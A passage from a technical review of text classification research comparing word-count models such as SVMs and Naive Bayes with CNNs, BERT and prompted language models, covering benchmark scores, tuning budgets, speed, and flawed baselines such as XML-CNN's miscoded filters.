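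### Why topics are easier than sentiment

The topic of a text often depends on a few distinctive words, and a classifier that finds them does not need their order. Shen and colleagues trained a version of SWEM on Yahoo Answers that keeps only the maximum of each vector entry across a text's words, then looked up which words had the largest values in each entry. These words included "system32", "cobol" and "dhcp" for one entry, and "fossil", "volcanic" and "ecosystem" for another.

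They tested this directly by shuffling the words in every training text and training an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. The test texts kept their normal order. On Yahoo Answers, accuracy barely changed (72.78% before shuffling and 72.89% after). On two-class Yelp reviews, it fell from 95.11% to 93.49%, or about a third more mistakes. One review that the network got wrong only after shuffling praised the friendly staff but called the food "just okay, not great", which can look like praise if word order is ignored.

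Preserving a little local word order recovers most of this loss. Another version of SWEM averages the word vectors within short windows and takes the maximum across windows. It scored 95.81% on two-class Yelp, slightly above the 29-layer network. Single sentences are harder because they contain fewer clues. On MR, using Kim's evaluation procedure, the best version of SWEM scored 78.2%, compared with 81.5% for Kim's network.

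*Evaluating Text Classification*, a larger benchmark by Reusens, Stevens and colleagues, tuned 11 combinations of model and text representation on 20 datasets and averaged the results over ten seeds. These included a convolutional network that followed Kim's design and started from pre-trained word vectors. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with improved pre-training. The scores below are macro-F1.

| Dataset | Type of label | Logistic regression on TF-IDF | CNN | RoBERTa |
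|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | topic | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| AG News | topic | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Web of Science | topic | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| BBC | topic | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| IMDb | sentiment | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| MR | sentiment | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Customer Reviews | sentiment | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Logistic regression was competitive with RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, on topic classification, but trailed it by 6 to 13 points on three of the four sentiment datasets. The gap was smallest on IMDb, where reviews are long enough to contain several clues. The tuned convolutional network was no better than logistic regression on topics and slightly better on sentiment, where it still trailed RoBERTa.

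Across all 20 datasets, Reusens and colleagues found no significant difference between RoBERTa, logistic regression on TF-IDF and a bidirectional LSTM. This result probably makes the simple models look better than they are relative to RoBERTa. On Customer Reviews and three other datasets, RoBERTa gave nearly every text the same label or scored well only on accuracy, which usually means that a classifier favours the largest class. Failed fine-tuning would explain all four cases. Reusens and colleagues instead blame uneven class sizes and, for sarcasm, pre-training on mostly non-sarcastic text, but one of the sarcasm datasets was balanced, and customer reviews are ordinary prose.

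### Long documents

Long documents give a word-count model more evidence, but a transformer may process only part of the text. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and standard software discards the rest. *Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences on six legal datasets from the LexGLUE benchmark. It compares linear SVMs on single-word TF-IDF features with BERT, tuned but otherwise run in the usual way. The table also includes the BERT scores published by LexGLUE's creators, Chalkidis and colleagues. All scores are micro-F1 percentages.

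| Dataset | SVM with fitted thresholds | BERT, run in the usual way | BERT, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A), human rights cases | 68.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| ECtHR (B), human rights cases | 76.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| SCOTUS, US Supreme Court opinions | 78.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| EUR-LEX, EU laws | 74.7 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| LEDGAR, contract clauses | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| UNFAIR-ToS, terms of service | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

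On the human rights cases, the two BERT columns differ by more than nine points because Chalkidis and colleagues split the documents into segments instead of cutting them off at 512 tokens. They used up to 64 segments of at most 128 tokens per document, ran BERT on each segment and combined the results with a second transformer. Lin and colleagues reproduced the published scores when they did the same. Someone who ran BERT in the usual way, with the cutoff, would have got a model worse than an SVM, and might not have noticed without the SVM's score.

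On Supreme Court opinions, BERT scored about ten points below the SVM. Truncation does not explain this gap, because Chalkidis and colleagues split those documents too. Longformer and BigBird, transformers designed for long inputs, scored about 73. A BERT model pre-trained on court decisions scored 76.6, so much of BERT's deficit may come from its lack of pre-training on legal language.

The SVM had two advantages in this comparison. It trained on both the training and validation data, while BERT trained only on the training data. It also used a separately fitted threshold for each label, which raised its score on EUR-LEX from 72.0 to 74.7. Thresholds can be fitted to a transformer's outputs too, so that gain is not specific to word counts. The SVM's lead on Supreme Court opinions does not depend on fitted thresholds, since it scored 78.1 without them.

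Newer encoders accept longer inputs, such as ModernBERT's 8,192 tokens. Truncation is therefore a weaker reason to prefer word-count models than it was in 2023, though it still affects anyone who uses an older model with default settings.

### Many categories and few examples

Word-count models can also do well when there are thousands of labels, but the evidence is thin. EconBiz, a collection of economics papers, has 5,661 labels and nearly a million training texts. Scherp and colleagues report a sample-based F1 of 45.38 for a neural network with one wide hidden layer and TF-IDF inputs, 42.08 for BERT-base and 45.63 for T5-base. They suggest that a model trained from scratch adapts more easily to labels that are mostly very rare.

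Other datasets do not show the same pattern. With 531 product categories on Amazon, the word-count network scored 80.32 and BERT-base 86.69. With 298 categories of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 94.91 and 97.66. Undertrained transformers could also explain the EconBiz result, since BERT-large scored only 33.62 there, well below the smaller BERT-base. Among the survey's seven multi-label datasets, the word-count network had its largest deficit on GoEmotions, which labels Reddit comments by emotion. It scored 40.07 there and BERT-base 54.18, even though the dataset has just 28 labels, so the kind of label seems to matter more than the number.

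The number of labelled examples also matters, because pre-training gives a transformer a head start. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, with a word-count model, Complement Naive Bayes, on varying amounts of training data. Complement Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in texts outside each class, then favours the class whose outside texts least resemble the new text. DistilBERT overtook it at about 250 examples on both AG News and Amazon reviews labelled by sentiment.

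On 20 Newsgroups, DistilBERT never caught up with Naive Bayes. Even with all 11,314 training posts, it reached 67.2%, compared with 71.2% for Naive Bayes. Sada and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent labels and to having only about 565 posts per class. They had removed the posts' headers and footers, which helps explain why these scores are so much lower than those in the survey. A larger fine-tuned transformer, Qwen3-8B, reached 76.3%, so DistilBERT's result does not show that transformers in general are unsuited to the task.

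### Unfamiliar text

A classifier often has to handle text unlike its training data. This might hurt word-count models more, since they cannot connect a new word with a familiar one of similar meaning. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested this at the Polish company Billennium while building a classifier for five kinds of harmful text: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT, and compared it with logistic regression on TF-IDF features of words, two-word phrases and short character sequences.

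On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, logistic regression reached a macro-F1 of 0.868 and HerBERT 0.911. Górski and colleagues then tested both models on *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 prompts written as instructions to a chatbot, whereas most of the training texts were statements. Logistic regression fell to 0.462 and HerBERT to 0.496. Both models lost about 0.41, so by this measure the shift hurt the word-count model no more than the transformer.

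In micro-F1, by contrast, HerBERT's lead grows from 0.08 to 0.14. But 97% of the new prompts concern crime, so a classifier that flagged every prompt as crime and nothing else would score 0.910, above both models. Macro-F1 is also unreliable here, because the vulgarity category had only four positive examples in the test split.

HerBERT ranked the new prompts better than its score of 0.496 suggests. Its probabilities for harmful text had dropped, so many fell below thresholds chosen on familiar data. When Górski and colleagues rescaled the probabilities and refitted the thresholds on 172 of the new prompts, HerBERT scored 0.699 on the other 348. But because the new set contains almost no safe text, those thresholds also flagged every safe text as crime, so they are unusable in practice. The word-count model did not get the same adjustment, so its score of 0.462 cannot fairly be compared with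 HerBERT's 0.699.

### Prompted language models

A prompted language model can classify text with no training examples, or with a few included in the prompt. Most of the survey's prompted results come from GPT-3.5, released in 2022. With 16 examples per class, it scored 91.58% on R8 and 91.56% on R52, below the unigram SVM on both. On MR it scored 89.15%, higher than BERT-base and about 12 points higher than the best SVM.

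A more elaborate method raised GPT-3.5's scores to 98.78% on R8, 96.95% on R52 and 92.39% on MR. The model listed clues before choosing a label, and a majority vote over several runs decided the final answer. But the method relied on a fine-tuned RoBERTa to select the most relevant examples for each text. As Scherp and colleagues point out, anyone with that RoBERTa model could use it as the classifier.

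Sada and colleagues tested newer models, all with open weights. They trained Naive Bayes, DistilBERT and Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 labelled examples per dataset and gave the prompted models none. Scores are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Amazon (sentiment) | AG News (topic) | 20 Newsgroups (topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement Naive Bayes | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 90.6 | 67.2 |
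| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 97.4 | 83.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 98.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters), prompted | 98.0 | 88.2 | 72.6 |

Prompted models led Naive Bayes by about ten points on sentiment and roughly matched or trailed it on topics. Larger models did no better on topics. Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 97.8% on Amazon sentiment and 87.0% on AG News topics. Sada and colleagues suggest that the 397-billion-parameter model overthinks simple topic questions. Another possible reason is that topic labels follow conventions that are not in the prompt. A story about a government's dispute with an oil company could be World or Business news, and a model trained on AG News learns which label the dataset's creators tended to choose.

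Naive Bayes and Qwen3.6-27B tie on AG News, but the language model may be about three points better. The prompted models classified only 500 texts, which gives their scores a margin of error of nearly three points, while the Naive Bayes score comes from 2,000. In a later experiment that combined the two models, Naive Bayes scored 85.6% and the language model 88.8%, apparently on the same 500 texts.

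The language models' ten-point lead on Amazon sentiment, by contrast, may be partly due to memory. Amazon reviews have been public for years, so the models may have seen the test texts during pre-training. On another sentiment task, which the models were less likely to have seen, Naive Bayes scored 81.7% and the prompted model 73.0%.

Prompting looks weakest when there are many labels. On RCV1-V2, a news collection with 103 topics, Scherp and colleagues list a micro-F1 of 51.35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo prompted without examples, 80.45 for the word-count network and 86.38 for BERT-base. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. Longer reasoning may not solve the problem, though. Scherp and colleagues cite a study by Guo, Zhang and Qin in which simple step-by-step prompts added one to three points on large models, while more complex reasoning often failed to beat simpler methods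 and took as many as a hundred times more tokens.

Fine-tuning the language model makes better use of labelled data. In Sada and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B beat every prompted model on both topic datasets, though it was the smallest of the language models. But fine-tuning a large model does not guarantee a good classifier. On ohsumed, the survey lists a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B at 68.02%, below an SVM with default settings at 69.30%. The survey's highest score on that dataset, 77.41%, came from a series of seven fine-tuned Llama 2 models.

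When labelled data is scarce, a prompted model is usually the better starting point. In Sada and colleagues' tests, Naive Bayes needed about 10,000 examples to match or approach the prompted 27-billion-parameter model on topic classification, and it never did on Amazon reviews. Fine-tuned transformers can need far fewer examples. Scherp and colleagues cite work by Pecher and colleagues in which 100 labelled examples per class were sometimes enough for a fine-tuned model to beat prompting.

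### Speed and energy

Word-count models take much less compute to train. On the LexGLUE datasets, Lin and colleagues trained their SVMs on a CPU in two seconds to 51 minutes, while tuning and training BERT took 3 to 44 hours on four GPUs. The SVMs had between 50,000 and 15 million weights, and BERT had 110 million.

The difference remains when the models are in use. Sada and colleagues measured how many texts per second each model could classify on one machine, with the neural models running on a consumer GPU. The times and energy for ten million texts are calculated from their measurements.

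| Model | Texts per second | Time for ten million texts | Energy for ten million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, on a CPU | 7,979 | 21 minutes | 0.05 kWh |
| DistilBERT | 1,678 | 1.7 hours | 0.6 kWh |
| OLMo-2-1B, a small language model | 200 | 14 hours | 4.7 kWh |

The energy figure for Naive Bayes assumes that the CPU drew its rated maximum of about 150 watts, because Sada and colleagues could not measure its power draw directly. The figures for the other two models include only GPU energy.

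Sada and colleagues attribute the language model's slowness to memory bandwidth, but bandwidth does not explain why its speed levelled off at 200 texts per second. To process a text, the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory, about 2.96 gigabytes. At 936 gigabytes per second, this takes 3.2 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 316 texts per second if the GPU handles one text at a time. But the model reached its top speed with eight texts at once, and reading the weights once for all eight would raise the limit to about 2,500 per second. Better software might therefore narrow the gap.

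The models that scored well when prompted are far larger than OLMo-2-1B. Qwen3.6-27B took between 13 and 19 seconds per text when prompted without examples, including the time to generate its reasoning. Naive Bayes took less than 0.15 milliseconds. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B took between 42 and 97 milliseconds, because it outputs a label directly instead of writing an answer. With labelled data available, it was more accurate on topics than the larger prompted models and more than a hundred times faster.

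A simple model can also handle the easy texts and pass the rest to a language model. Sada and colleagues forwarded only the texts on which Naive Bayes had low confidence. On Amazon reviews, forwarding 43% of the texts gave 97.2% accuracy, close to the 97.8% from sending everything to the language model. On AG News, forwarding 24% gave 89.6%, slightly better than either model alone, but the lead over the language model was about four texts out of 500. On 20 Newsgroups, forwarding texts added cost without improving accuracy, because Naive Bayes was already as good as the language model.

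## How tuning effort changes which model wins

A neural network's score depends partly on its design and partly on how well its hyperparameters suit the dataset. Tuning means training a model several times with different hyperparameters and keeping the version that scores best on the validation set. The search space is the range of values that researchers allow for each hyperparameter. The tuning budget is the number of combinations they try, or the computing time they use. A model with a larger budget or a better search space than its rival can win even if its design is no better.

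### What the settings do

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. At each step, training works out how the error L would change if a weight w increased slightly, then moves the weight the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose a model has one weight, w, its error is w², and training starts at w = 1. The derivative is 2w, so a rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards the best value, zero. A rate of 0.001 moves it only to 0.998, so training takes far longer. A rate of 1.1 overshoots to −1.2, then to 1.44, and the error grows with every step. In a pre-trained model, the first few steps at a high rate may also overwrite much of what the model learned in pre-training.

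A network needs enough training to learn the task, but if training continues too long, it starts to memorize its training examples. Many researchers use early stopping, which ends training when the validation score has not improved for a set number of passes through the data. Dropout also limits memorization, but a very high dropout rate leaves the network too little information to learn from.

Zhang and Wallace measured how much such choices matter for Kim's convolutional network. They started from Kim's settings, changed one at a time, and repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times for each value. On MR, a network with 100 filters of a single width got these average accuracies:

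| Filter width in words | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 77.85 | 80.48 | 81.13 | 81.65 | 81.43 | 81.26 | 80.91 |

A linear SVM using counts of single words and two-word phrases scored 78.24% on the same task. The convolutional network scored below the SVM when its filters were one word wide and more than two points above it when they were three words wide. Few people would choose a width of one, since such a filter cannot detect word order. Among the more plausible widths, from three words to thirty, accuracy varied by only 1.2 points.

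The best filter width depends on the dataset. On TREC, where questions average ten words, widths of three and five did best, and combining widths 14, 15 and 16 lowered accuracy by about a point. Dropout rates up to 0.5 made little difference, but a rate of 0.9 lowered accuracy by about 10% on one dataset of review sentences. Using more than 600 filters per width helped little and often reduced accuracy. Replacing max-pooling with an average reduced accuracy much more than any reasonable dropout rate did.

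The best combination that Zhang and Wallace tried, 400 filters of width seven, scored 81.73% on MR, compared with 81.24% for Kim's original settings in the same experiments. That half-point gain is far too small to close the gap of about five points between Kim's network and BERT on that dataset. However, Zhang and Wallace varied one kind of setting at a time, so they could have missed settings that work well together. They also used an algorithm that adapts the learning rate automatically, and always used early stopping on a random 10% of the training data, so their study doesn't measure how much a badly chosen learning rate or stopping point would lower the score.

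### The best score to expect from a given budget

Since more trials give a model more chances at a high score, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best validation score that researchers can expect at each budget. Suppose they draw n combinations of settings at random, train a model with each and keep the best. Let V be the validation score of a single random trial. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n scores fall below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is then

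E = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all possible scores. Researchers can estimate P(V ≤ v) as the share of their trials that scored v or less, so the calculation needs no training beyond the search they have already done.

Suppose five settings of model A score 80, 84, 86, 88 and 92, and five settings of model B score 87, 88, 88, 89 and 90. Model A has the highest score, but three of its five settings score lower than all of B's.

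| Trials (n) | Expected best score, A | Expected best score, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| 2 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| 3 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 89.6 |

With one trial, the expected best score is the average, and B leads by 2.4 points. With five, the chance of drawing A's best setting at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and A leads by 0.9. The better choice therefore depends on how many trials someone has time to run.

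The formula assumes that the n draws come from the observed trials with replacement, so five draws can pick one trial twice and miss another. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average whenever n is above one and the scores vary. Their alternative takes the highest score in every possible group of n different trials and averages the results:

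U = Σⱼ [C(j−1, n−1) / C(B, n)] · v₍ⱼ₎

Here B is the total number of trials, v₍ⱼ₎ is the jth lowest score and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, there is only one way to choose five different trials from five, so the estimates at n = 5 become 92.0 for model A and 90.0 for model B. The original formula gives an estimate 1.5 points lower for model A but only 0.4 points lower for model B.

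This bias can hide the advantage of a model that needs a lot of tuning. Tang and colleagues simulated tuning searches based on real results for classifying Reuters documents. An LSTM was harder to tune than a simple feed-forward network but did better after enough trials. When each search had 25 trials, the original formula wrongly ranked the simpler network higher for budgets of 20 to 25. With 50 trials per search, a common method of computing 95% confidence intervals for the expected best score produced intervals that contained the true value only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20.

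### Rankings that change with the budget

Dodge and colleagues used their formula to compare a convolutional network with logistic regression on word and phrase counts. They gave each model 50 random trials on the five-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose labels range from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets up to about ten trials, and the convolutional network led after that. The network's final lead was small, 40.5% against 39.8% in best validation accuracy.

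How much tuning it takes for the lead to change depends on the search space. Dodge and colleagues drew the convolutional network's learning rates from between 0.000001 and 0.1, with each factor of ten equally likely. If the network trained well in only one of those five bands, each trial would have a 20% chance of landing in it, and ten trials would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once. Someone who knew the good band was one of two would have a 94% chance after four trials. Experience with a model can therefore replace much of its tuning budget.

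Logistic regression's early lead lasts much longer when the tuning budget is measured in seconds instead of trials. One trial took 39 seconds for the convolutional network on a GPU and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a laptop-class processor, so logistic regression could finish all 50 trials in the time the network needed for two.

The tuning budget can also change conclusions about pre-training. ELMo is a pre-trained recurrent network that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Peters and colleagues had found that keeping ELMo's weights fixed worked better than fine-tuning them. Dodge and colleagues got the same result on two-class sentiment classification with between about six hours and a day of tuning, but with ten days, fine-tuning worked better. With less than two hours, ordinary pre-trained word vectors did better than either version of ELMo because each trial with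 them took much less time.

In another case, Dodge and colleagues found signs that researchers had tuned a new model more than its baselines. Khot and colleagues had introduced SciTail, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, together with a graph-based model called DGEM that scored higher than three existing methods. In a random search, the simplest baseline took about two trials to match its published score, while DGEM took about 20. With more trials, all four models scored well above their published results, and which model led depended on the number of trials. These figures are rough because Khot and colleagues did not report how they tuned, so Dodge and colleagues had to guess reasonable search spaces.

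### Learning rates and BERT's published scores

Unequal tuning can make transformers look weak too. Scherp and colleagues found that papers reported very different scores for BERT-base on the same datasets. To see how much the learning rate contributed, they trained the model at two rates and kept preprocessing, batch size and other settings constant. The table compares their averages over five runs with results from four other papers.

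| Learning rate | Source of the score | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | Scherp and colleagues | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| 0.00005 | another paper | 95.55 | 65.71 | – |
| 0.000035 | Scherp and colleagues | 97.13 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
| 0.00002 | another paper | 96.22 | 70.53 | 85.71 |
| 0.00001 | another paper | 96.26 | 68.74 | 85.88 |
| 0.00001 | another paper | 96.4 | 70.5 | 85.7 |

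Lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.000035 raised accuracy by 2.1 points on ohsumed, 1.0 on R52 and 0.3 on MR. DistilBERT was even more sensitive, gaining 2.6 points on ohsumed and 1.6 on R52 when Scherp and colleagues lowered its rate from 0.00005 to 0.000045.

The learning rate does not explain everything, though. At a rate of 0.00005, another research group's BERT scored 5.8 points lower on ohsumed than the survey's. RoBERTa showed a similar gap at the same rate, with scores of 75.08 and 70.7. Batch size, preprocessing, the number of training passes and code differences could all contribute.

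The survey's own BERT scores may also be slightly too high. Scherp and colleagues describe setting aside validation data only for their multi-label experiments, so they may have chosen the single-label settings using test scores.

The lowest BERT scores in the survey, 60.46 on ohsumed and 76.13 on MR, are more than ten points below the highest. They come from *Integrating information by Kullback–Leibler constraint for text classification* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which used BERT as a baseline for a new model, GLTC. GLTC is a graph neural network, which links words that occur together and updates each word's vector from its neighbours' vectors. One part of the model learns from links across the whole collection and another from the local meaning of each text. During training, a penalty keeps the second part's output close to the first's. The next table compares GLTC with both versions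 of BERT and with the survey's single-word SVM.

| Model | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, as run by Yin and colleagues | 96.78 | 91.35 | 60.46 | 76.13 |
| GLTC | 98.17 | 95.77 | 71.82 | 80.29 |
| BERT at a rate of 0.000035, as run by Scherp and colleagues | 98.19 | 97.13 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
| Single-word SVM with default settings | 97.49 | 94.70 | 67.40 | 76.36 |

GLTC beats the BERT baseline in its own paper by 4.2 points on MR and 11.4 on ohsumed, but it trails the survey's better-tuned BERT by 6.6 and 1.7 points. BERT's lead on MR does not depend on fine adjustments, since every BERT score in the survey is at least five points above GLTC's. Its lead on ohsumed depends on the learning rate, because BERT scored 71.46 at the other rate the survey tried, just below GLTC.

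Scherp and colleagues suspect that poor settings, such as too high a learning rate, caused the low BERT scores. This remains a hypothesis because Yin and colleagues did not report their settings. They also applied special preprocessing to the text. If that removed words or punctuation that BERT relies on, BERT could have scored badly even with careful tuning.

A simple baseline would have revealed the problem, whatever its cause. Yin and colleagues' BERT scored below an untuned SVM on all four datasets, including MR, where pre-training usually gives BERT a lead of about ten points. Running the SVM on the same text would have given a researcher good reason to check the BERT runs before treating a win over them as progress.

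### A medical-coding baseline that nobody re-tuned

A weak baseline can make comparisons in many later papers misleading if researchers copy its scores. This happened with a convolutional network (CNN) for medical coding, the task of assigning standard diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital documents. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) compared a CNN based on Kim's design with a network called CAML on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. CAML replaced max-pooling with an attention layer, which takes a weighted average over all positions in the document.

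Mullenbach and colleagues tuned both CAML and the CNN on the full set of 8,922 codes, where CAML had a micro-F1 of 0.539 and the CNN 0.419. They then trained both on a smaller task with only the 50 most common codes, without retuning the filters, dropout or learning rate, and CAML scored slightly below the CNN. They suspected that CAML's filters, which were ten words wide, suited larger datasets, and wrote that tuning would probably improve all its scores on the smaller task. Later researchers nevertheless copied the untuned scores as baselines for new models.

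Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this tuning in *Parameter Selection*. They first ran both networks with the original settings and got nearly the same scores as Mullenbach and colleagues, so a difference in code is unlikely to explain the results after tuning. They then searched a grid of six filter counts, five filter widths and four dropout rates, and chose the best models on validation data. They averaged the scores after tuning over three seeds.

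| Model | Micro-F1, original settings | Micro-F1, tuned | Macro-F1, original settings | Macro-F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.625 | 0.659 | 0.576 | 0.606 |
| CAML | 0.614 | 0.684 | 0.532 | 0.635 |

Tuning raised CAML's micro-F1 by 0.070 and reversed the ranking. Attention had seemed to help only when there were thousands of codes, but after tuning it helped on the smaller task too.

The new scores also cast doubt on three years of reported improvements. Liu and colleagues listed 13 results from papers that had used the original scores for comparison. Twelve have a higher micro-F1 than the original CAML, but only three beat the tuned version, and a fourth ties with it. Two of those three also use extra information, such as descriptions of the codes or a medical knowledge graph. The third, LAAT, has the highest score, 0.715. It adds an LSTM before the attention layer, but it also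 processes up to 4,000 tokens of each document, compared with 2,500 for CAML, so its lead may not come entirely from its design.

Liu and colleagues compared a newly tuned baseline, CAML, with published scores for newer models, some of which might also improve with more tuning. The comparison therefore does not show that the other models are worse than CAML. They conclude that the amount of progress is unclear.

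The only transformer on the list, BERT-large, has a micro-F1 of 0.605, below the tuned CNN's 0.659, but it may have been at a serious disadvantage. If its developer cut documents off at BERT's usual limit of 512 tokens, its input was at most about a fifth as long as the CNN's could be. Nobody re-tuned BERT for this comparison either.

### What counts as a fair budget

Giving every model the same number of trials can still favour models with few settings. If researchers try three values of each setting, a model with two settings has 9 possible combinations and a model with five has 243. Twenty trials would cover all 9 combinations but less than a tenth of the 243. A trial also takes more computation for some models than for others, as the example of logistic regression and the convolutional network showed.

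Giving each model equal computing time avoids the second problem. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for optimizers (the algorithms that update a network's weights during training), recommends equal computational budgets, especially when methods have different numbers of settings. But computing time depends on the hardware and on how efficient the code is. An equal time budget also gives fast models many extra trials, which help little if nearly all their settings score about the same.

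Neither measure includes the effort spent on a model before the comparison began. Dodge and colleagues based the convolutional network's search space on the study by Zhang and Wallace, who had trained 9,000 networks just to establish how much scores vary under Kim's settings (ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times on each of nine datasets). The budget of 50 trials leaves out this work. Logistic regression also benefited from an earlier tuning study, which supplied its search space. A new model has no such history, although its inventors usually understand it better than they understand the baselines. Dodge and colleagues concluded that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

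Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, proposed treating the search space as part of the method. They define an optimizer as an update rule and a probability distribution over its settings. The distribution must stay the same for every dataset, so nobody can quietly narrow a favoured method's search space. In text classification, this would mean publishing a convolutional network with the ranges from which others should draw its filter widths and learning rates. A well-designed method would then score badly if its inventors chose poor ranges. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), another optimizer benchmark, notes that the choice of distribution affects how well a method does in random search.

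Teja S and colleagues also object to judging methods only by their best scores. They argue that a method that scores well with little tuning is much more useful than one that reaches the top score only after a careful search. In their tests on nine tasks, the most reliable choice was Adam, a widely used optimizer, with only its learning rate tuned. This held even for large tuning budgets, although older methods sometimes reached the best score after careful tuning. The researchers do not consider ease of tuning enough on its own, since a method could be equally poor at every setting.

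On this view, giving all models a small tuning budget is a fair test of what most users will get. The argument is strong for choosing a classifier, because doing well in the first few trials is an advantage of logistic regression, and losing two points after a small change in learning rate would be a drawback of BERT. But it doesn't help determine whether self-attention is a better design than convolution, because a model may work well immediately thanks to default settings that other people spent years finding. Reporting the expected best score at every budget helps with both questions, since the start of the curve shows how easy a model is to use and the end shows what it can achieve.

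Dodge and colleagues point out that if a model with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning for the winner would not change the result. If the model with the large budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both. BERT's half-point lead over the survey's SVM on R8 is therefore inconclusive, because Scherp and colleagues tuned BERT but left the SVM at its default settings. Tuning is much less likely to explain BERT's ten-point lead over the same SVM on MR. Zhang and Wallace tuned an SVM on MR, and even with more training data it scored 78.24%, more than eight points below BERT.

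Readers can apply this rule only if they know how much tuning each model received, and researchers often leave that out. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a major conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings found, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

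## Baselines weakened by coding and scoring errors

More tuning does not help a baseline if its code contains a mistake or if researchers score the new method more generously. Both have happened in text classification. In one case, a coding error lowered the score of Kim's convolutional network by about 30 points. In another, a scoring rule made a file-compression program look more accurate than BERT on several datasets.

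### A convolutional network with sideways filters

In 2017, Liu, Chang, Wu and Yang introduced XML-CNN, an extension of Kim's network for tasks with thousands of possible labels. On EUR-Lex, they reported a P@1 of 76.38 for XML-CNN and 42.84 for Kim's network. Many later papers used XML-CNN as a baseline. When Chen and colleagues examined the released code in 2022, they found that it did not implement the network described in the paper.

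XML-CNN was meant to change Kim's network in three ways:

- It replaces the softmax loss, −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ, with −Σ [yᵢ log σ(sᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(sᵢ))]. Here yᵢ is 1 for a true label and 0 for any other, pᵢ is the label's softmax probability, and σ(sᵢ) is the sigmoid of its score.
- It adds a hidden layer between the pooled values and the output.
- It uses dynamic max-pooling, which splits each feature map into a few equal parts and keeps the largest value from each. This preserves some information about where in the document a pattern occurred.

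The first fault was that the filters in the XML-CNN code ran in the wrong direction. A document of 500 words, with 300 numbers per word vector, forms a table of 500 rows and 300 columns. Kim's filters cover a few whole rows and move down the table, but the filters in the XML-CNN code covered a few whole columns and moved across it. Such a filter spans every word at once and has separate weights for each word position, so what it learns about "fishing quota" at the start of a document does not carry over to the same phrase near the end. It also groups adjacent entries of a word vector, although their order means nothing.

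The second fault was in the pooling. Suppose a feature map contains 1, 5, 2, 0, 3 and 1. Dynamic max-pooling with two parts keeps 5 and 3. The code instead took the larger value of every adjacent pair, which gives 5, 5, 2, 3 and 3. This shortens the list by only one value, so it does almost no pooling.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each fault on EUR-Lex. They trained every network with the multi-label loss and kept the other settings from the released code.

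| Network | Filters move along | Pooling | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's network, with sideways filters | vector entries | one maximum | 45.38 |
| Kim's network, as Kim described it | words | one maximum | 75.83 |
| XML-CNN, as coded | vector entries | adjacent pairs | 75.96 |
| XML-CNN, with only the pooling fault | words | adjacent pairs | 58.09 |
| XML-CNN, with only the filter fault | vector entries | four parts | 63.03 |
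| XML-CNN, as described | words | four parts | 75.73 |

Either fault alone lowers XML-CNN's score by more than 12 points, but together they cancel out. Kim's network keeps only one value per filter, so nothing offsets the sideways filters, and its score drops by 30 points. When both networks are coded as described, they score almost the same.

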